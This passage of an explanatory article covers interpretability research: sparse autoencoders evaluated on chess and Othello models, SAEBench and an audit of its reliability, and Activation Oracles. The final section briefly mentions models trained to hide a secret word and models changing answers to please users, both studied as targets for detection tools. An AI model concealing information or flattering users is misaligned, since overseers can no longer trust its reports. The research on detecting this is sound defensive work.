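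Coverage is even harder to interpret, because nobody knows what a perfect SAE would score. If the model represents common groups of pieces, an SAE that describes it faithfully should score well below 1. Coverage also depends on which properties are chosen. For pins and forks, the best SAE features had coverage scores of only 0.33 and 0.38, but linear probes also scored only 0.67 and 0.68. Chess-GPT may not represent pins and forks in a simple form, in which case the low coverage wouldn't indicate a flaw in the SAEs.

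An Othello experiment from before Karvonen's project shows how much an SAE's results depend on the test. Other researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on their own Othello model and looked for single features that could identify the state of a square. They found nine, whereas linear probes could read 180 states. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which is fairly easy because a square stays empty until someone plays there.

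Accounts of this result differ because the researchers later raised the count to 33, after readers suggested trying earlier layers and using separate weights for the encoder and decoder. Karvonen cites 33 and compares it with all 192 possible states, while the total of 180 leaves out the four central squares. He also describes the test as one of precision and recall, but it used AUROC with a cut-off of 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a feature is stronger in a random position with the property than in one without it.

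That model was weaker than the original Othello-GPT, with a 5% error rate on next-move predictions. This probably doesn't explain the low count, because another group had found a similar result with the original model. The layer seems to matter more. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports many features for the contents of single squares in Othello-GPT's middle layers, and features for legal moves in later layers. It used SAEs trained on the output of each component rather than on the residual stream. By layer 6, the layer used in the first experiment, the model may rely less on single squares. Even so, Karvonen's SAEs at that layer could reconstruct 95% of the board when he combined features.

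Davis and colleagues provide better evidence that SAEs can lose information about the board. They trained ordinary linear probes on SAE features, so their comparison doesn't depend on the crude reconstruction rule. On their own 12-layer chess model, probes on the residual stream got up to 95% of squares right. Probes on the SAE features got at most 88%, and at most 79% in the first six layers. A probe trained only on the model's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, got 78%.

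A linear probe on the features can compute anything that a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction can, because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the features. If the reconstruction had kept the board in linear form, a well-trained probe on the features should have found it. These SAEs nevertheless scored well on the usual measures, with an average loss recovered of 0.95 and a cosine similarity of 0.97 between the reconstructions and the original activations.

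The SAEs were also very sparse, with about 14 active features on average. A chess position can have 32 pieces, and the features must also capture everything else the model represents. The result shows that an SAE can lose much of the information about the board while doing well on standard measures, but a less sparse SAE might keep more of it.

### Whether the model uses the features

A feature can match a board property and still be tracking something else. In *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, Kutasov and Steinberg looked more closely at 30 features that had performed well as detectors of check. Some were more specific, such as one that responded to checks by a knight and another that responded to checks from the side by a rook or queen. When they raised all 30 features to 30% of their maximum strength, Chess-GPT became much more likely to move its king,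 even in positions where the king was not in check.

Game records also mark a check with a plus sign, as in "Nd4+", although the position already shows that the king is under attack. When Kutasov and Steinberg deleted the sign, the 30 features almost never fired. So the features seem to depend more on the plus sign than on the board, even though SAE features get a perfect score of 1.00 for check on both of Karvonen's metrics. The random-weight comparison didn't reveal this, presumably because an untrained network doesn't preserve the sign in a form that an SAE can detect.

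The model itself did have some information about the board. It predicted the plus sign correctly about 97% of the time, and after the deletion about 60% of its moves were still legal, down from nearly 100%. Kutasov and Steinberg expected a bigger drop if the model had lost all information about the check, though they didn't measure what that drop would be. A missing plus sign is also misleading, since in normal records it means there is no check. Kutasov and Steinberg did the project in five days and warn of possible bugs, but the test is simple and worth repeating for other properties that leave traces in the text.

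Davis and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion about using SAEs to edit a model. In their abstract, they report a success rate of 88% for edits with linear probes and 41% for edits based on SAEs. Both figures are the average probability of legal moves on a board with one piece removed, not the share of edits that succeeded. In their probe experiment, this probability was already 41.0% without any edit, so the SAE-based edits had almost no effect.

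Davis and colleagues tried two kinds of SAE-based edit. In the first, they trained a probe on the SAE features and used the decoder to convert the probe's weights into a vector for the residual stream. In the second, they compared average feature strengths in positions with and without the piece. Neither edit simply turns a single, well-understood feature up or down.

They argue that the main problem is that SAEs have no reason to divide the activations along chess concepts, rather than that sparsity loses information. Their own probe results suggest that lost information matters more than they allow. Edits to this model worked best between layers 3 and 7, where the SAE-based probes were barely better at reading the board than a probe on the input embeddings. If a probe can't detect a piece, a vector taken from it is unlikely to remove that piece. Kutasov and Steinberg's edits did change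 what Chess-GPT played, so not every edit made with an SAE fails.

SAEs did help Cao and colleagues with a different task, detecting illegal moves in Othello without labels. Their detector measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next, and looks for moves after which the shifts become unusually small. Its AUROC was about 0.68 on the raw activations (0.5 is chance) and about 0.75 on the features of a Gated SAE. Several other types of SAE also improved on the raw activations. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 0.94.

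## Comparing sparse autoencoders on language models with SAEBench

Coverage and board reconstruction need a list of facts to check. Nobody has such a list for ordinary text, so Karvonen and colleagues used eight partial tests in SAEBench instead. Most of these tests use concepts that people have already labelled, such as the language of a document or the profession of the person it describes. Language models represent far more than these concepts, so the labelled tests examine only a small fraction of each SAE's features.

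### The eight tests

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations, at a given L0 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether GPT-4o mini can describe a feature from examples, then use the description to predict which new passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well a classifier can recognize a concept, such as French text, from the single most relevant feature |
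| RAVEL | Whether changing some features can alter one fact about a city or person without altering others |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature fails to fire because more specific features have taken over part of its role |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features makes the model fail questions on dangerous biology but still answer unrelated ones |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing the features for a misleading cue, such as gender, makes a biased classifier more accurate |
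| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing the features for one class harms the classifier for that class and leaves the others alone |

Suppose the aim in RAVEL is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the local language. The SAE encodes the model's activations at "Paris" and at "Tokyo" into two lists of feature strengths. A mask, a list of on-off switches with one for each feature, sets which of the Paris strengths to replace with the Tokyo ones. The decoder converts the mixed list back into activations, which the model uses to complete sentences about Paris. The cause score measures how often the country changes as intended, and the isolation score measures how often the language stays the same. The final score is the average of the two.

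Karvonen and colleagues train the mask on 7,000 labelled examples and test it on another 3,000. The mask can select features but can't split them. If one feature stands for both "in France" and "French-speaking", no mask can change the country alone. A supervised method with more trainable parameters scored 0.87, which gives a rough upper limit.

SCR starts with a classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses, which can succeed by detecting gender. The test removes the features most associated with gender, 20 of them in the main results, and measures accuracy on a balanced set:

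SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a fair classifier − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 90%, the score is 0.5.

### The SAEs and the Matryoshka design

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, on the middle layers of two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters) and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, and the intended L0 ranged from 20 to 640. Not counting some one-off preparation, running all eight tests on a 16,000-feature SAE takes just under two hours on an RTX 3090, the type of card Karvonen had rented for Chess-GPT.

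Three of the seven designs, the standard SAE, the Gated SAE and the p-annealed SAE, came from the chess work. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The seventh design, Matryoshka, was designed to address feature absorption.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which Karvonen co-wrote, gives an example of absorption from a model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding female-words feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate Lily feature fired instead. Training for sparsity encourages this because it favors activating one feature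 over two. But anyone using the female-words feature to find female words would miss every occurrence of "Lily".

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The loss adds up their reconstruction errors:

loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m features. In the largest SAEs, m takes the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A small additional term helps keep features from falling out of use. If the feature for female words is among the first 2,048 and the Lily feature comes later, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct "Lily" without the Lily feature, so training encourages the general feature to keep firing.

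At an L0 of 40, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight tests (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), mainly at L0 values between 40 and 200. At higher values they often lost their lead, and the standard SAE had the best sparse probing scores of all, though it was worse than the others on most tests.

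Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability, but most SAE designs got worse on absorption and SCR as dictionary size increased. Matryoshka SAEs got only slightly worse on absorption and generally improved on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the other designs split general concepts into narrow ones. Removing 20 features takes out a smaller share of a larger SAE, which could also explain the decline on SCR, but the decline persisted when they varied the number removed. Undertraining may also contribute, because the largest SAEs were trained on no more text than the smallest.

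### Do the chess results carry over?

In the chess experiments, p-annealed SAEs were hard to distinguish from Gated SAEs on reconstruction and usually did best on the board metrics. On Gemma, at L0 values below 100, p-annealed SAEs did worse on loss recovered than every design except the standard SAE, while Gated SAEs came fourth of seven. At L0 values between 100 and 500, most designs performed about equally, but p-annealed and standard SAEs still lagged. On absorption, p-annealed SAEs consistently beat Gated ones.

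They also did well in *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025), which measures how features respond to pairs of stories that describe the same subject in contrasting ways. P-annealed and TopK SAEs scored as the most interpretable of the six designs tested, which did not include Matryoshka. This is weaker support than it seems, because Gulko and colleagues tuned their score to agree with SAEBench's interpretability scores.

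Matryoshka SAEs are a clearer example of how little a chess ranking can predict. When Bussmann and colleagues tested them on Chess-GPT, they found no significant advantage on coverage or board reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs scored about the same as other designs up to an L0 of about 150 and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues point out that 150 active features is a lot for a model whose activations have only 512 dimensions. This might explain the lower scores at high L0, but it doesn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage at low L0.

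One possible reason is that the board metrics mostly test equally specific facts, such as a knight on f3 or a pawn on e4, whereas the Matryoshka design protects general concepts from specific ones. Model size may also matter. The Matryoshka advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to that model's weaker representation of concepts such as professions.

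A larger dictionary improved the board scores but made most SAE designs worse at separating concepts on Gemma. A researcher who chose an SAE using chess alone would have had no reason to pick Matryoshka and might have expected a larger dictionary to help. In both chess and language models, though, L0 and loss recovered are poor guides to how an SAE will do on other tests.

Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new design to train several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way. Many scores depend on L0, so an apparent improvement may only reflect a difference in how many features the SAEs use. Sparser SAEs are often easier to interpret, while denser ones reconstruct better and score higher on RAVEL and TPP. An L0 between 50 and 150 is a reasonable compromise. The researchers also advise against combining the scores into one, because the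 tests use different scales, have different amounts of noise and matter to different users, so any weighting would be arbitrary.

### Chanin's audit

In May 2026 Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published an audit of it titled *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He examined sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sae-probes, a later addition to SAEBench that runs sparse probing on 113 datasets instead of five. He left out unlearning. He also left out absorption, which he had helped to implement, because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality.

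Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For SCR with ten features removed (SCR top-10), the standard deviation was 0.008. If someone runs the test once on each of two SAEs, the smallest difference they can trust at the 95% level is

2.78 × √2 × 0.008 ≈ 3.93 × 0.008 ≈ 0.03

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the statistical multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from five runs. The SAE's SCR score was 0.174, so a competitor would have to score about 18% higher or lower to reach the minimum difference. For TPP top-10, the minimum difference was 0.039, which is more than the SAE's score of 0.025. For sae-probes with a single feature, it was 0.004, on a score of 0.763.

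He then trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and tested them during training. With 500 features removed, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on. With ten removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin considers this a clear sign that the metrics are faulty. But the decline alone doesn't prove this, because training for sparsity can make an SAE worse at separating concepts, as absorption shows.

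His next experiment, which is harder to dismiss, has known answers, like the chess work. It uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. On SCR top-10, a perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. Among the trained SAEs, the rank correlation between SCR and how closely their features matched the true ones was +0.65 with ten features removed but −0.64 with 500. For TPP top-10 it was −0.03. Sparse probing did better. When the probe read 16 of the SAE's features, the correlations were between +0.49 and +0.87, provided the probe's target involved at least one known feature that the SAE could be expected to learn.

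Even the better tests often fail to distinguish very similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants: four measures related to reconstruction, two settings of sae-probes, and RAVEL's combined score. On SCR top-10, a different variant scored highest for each seed. This is a serious problem for a field that improves SAEs through small changes, since a researcher who trains each variant once may choose one that scored highest by chance.

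Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable of the tests, but it cannot detect damage to an SAE's decoder because it uses only the encoder. When he shuffled the decoder vectors so that each feature had the wrong one, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, while SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. SCR can therefore detect a badly broken SAE, even though it is unreliable for choosing between good ones.

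Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP, two of the five tests on which Matryoshka led. Noise probably doesn't explain the SCR lead, because Karvonen and colleagues report margins of 30–40%, which would be about 0.08 to 0.10 on a score of 0.26, well above the minimum of 0.03. But it's unclear whether a higher score means a better SAE. The lead on sparse probing also needs confirmation, because it comes from the five-dataset version, on which all the designs scored within a narrow range.

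The RAVEL result is more reliable because its combined score varies little between runs. The reduction in absorption is also too large to dismiss, though the test covers only the first letters of words, and Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs to fix this problem. Even with less absorption, nothing in the design guarantees that retraining the SAE will produce the same useful features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

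### Whether simpler methods do better

Ranking SAEs against one another doesn't show whether any of them is worth using. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 113 datasets that later became sae-probes. For each dataset, they trained classifiers on a model's activations using five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, and chose the one that did best on validation data. They then repeated the choice with classifiers trained on SAE features as an extra option.

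With plenty of balanced data, the SAE option scored best in validation on 14 datasets, but adding it slightly lowered average accuracy on new data. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more in difficult conditions. When data was scarce or one class was rare, adding the SAE option made no meaningful difference. When some training labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, SAE classifiers did worse on average than logistic regression. The experiment used JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, so it doesn't rule out better results with Matryoshka SAEs.

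Chanin cites similar findings on other tasks. In one study, prompting a model changed its behavior more effectively than steering it with SAE features. In another, baselines with random features matched trained SAEs on automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

SAEBench includes a version of the random-weight check from the chess work. SAEs trained on the real Pythia-1B model did much better on sparse probing and SCR than SAEs trained on a copy with random weights, but only slightly better on automated interpretability and worse on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues caution that TPP scores aren't comparable between the two models, because classifiers on the random-weight model start from lower accuracy.

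The SAEBench paper acknowledges that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks and says those tasks were kept to cover a wide range of abilities. Most of the tasks are relevant to practical problems, while sparse probing and absorption are diagnostic. That defence is reasonable for sparse probing, since an ordinary classifier may detect French more accurately without showing whether the SAE has a feature for French. It is less convincing for unlearning, where the goal is to remove the knowledge and a user would choose whatever works best.

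### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) later took a different approach to reading activations in *Activation Oracles*. They trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. The roughly one million training examples included questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a given activation. In one test, a model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A companion post published by Anthropic presents oracles as a complement to methods such as SAEs, which need far less compute to run and could in principle reveal things that nobody thought to ask about.

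*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that activation oracles' answers are often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles give confident but made-up answers when asked for detail. Many apparent successes may come from recovering the text near an activation and paraphrasing it, which much of the training rewards. On three tasks where this couldn't help, the oracles performed at or near chance. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem, they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.

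Karvonen then helped to supervise a follow-up, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), which accepts that vague and invented answers are real problems. Better training data and other changes raised the score on its new benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. Bauer and colleagues also found that accuracy can understate what an oracle detects, because some oracles answer "No" to almost everything. On a test of whether a model had changed its answer to please the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUROC was 0.83. The improved oracles still make things up frequently, and Bauer and colleagues note that reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same insight as using an oracle.
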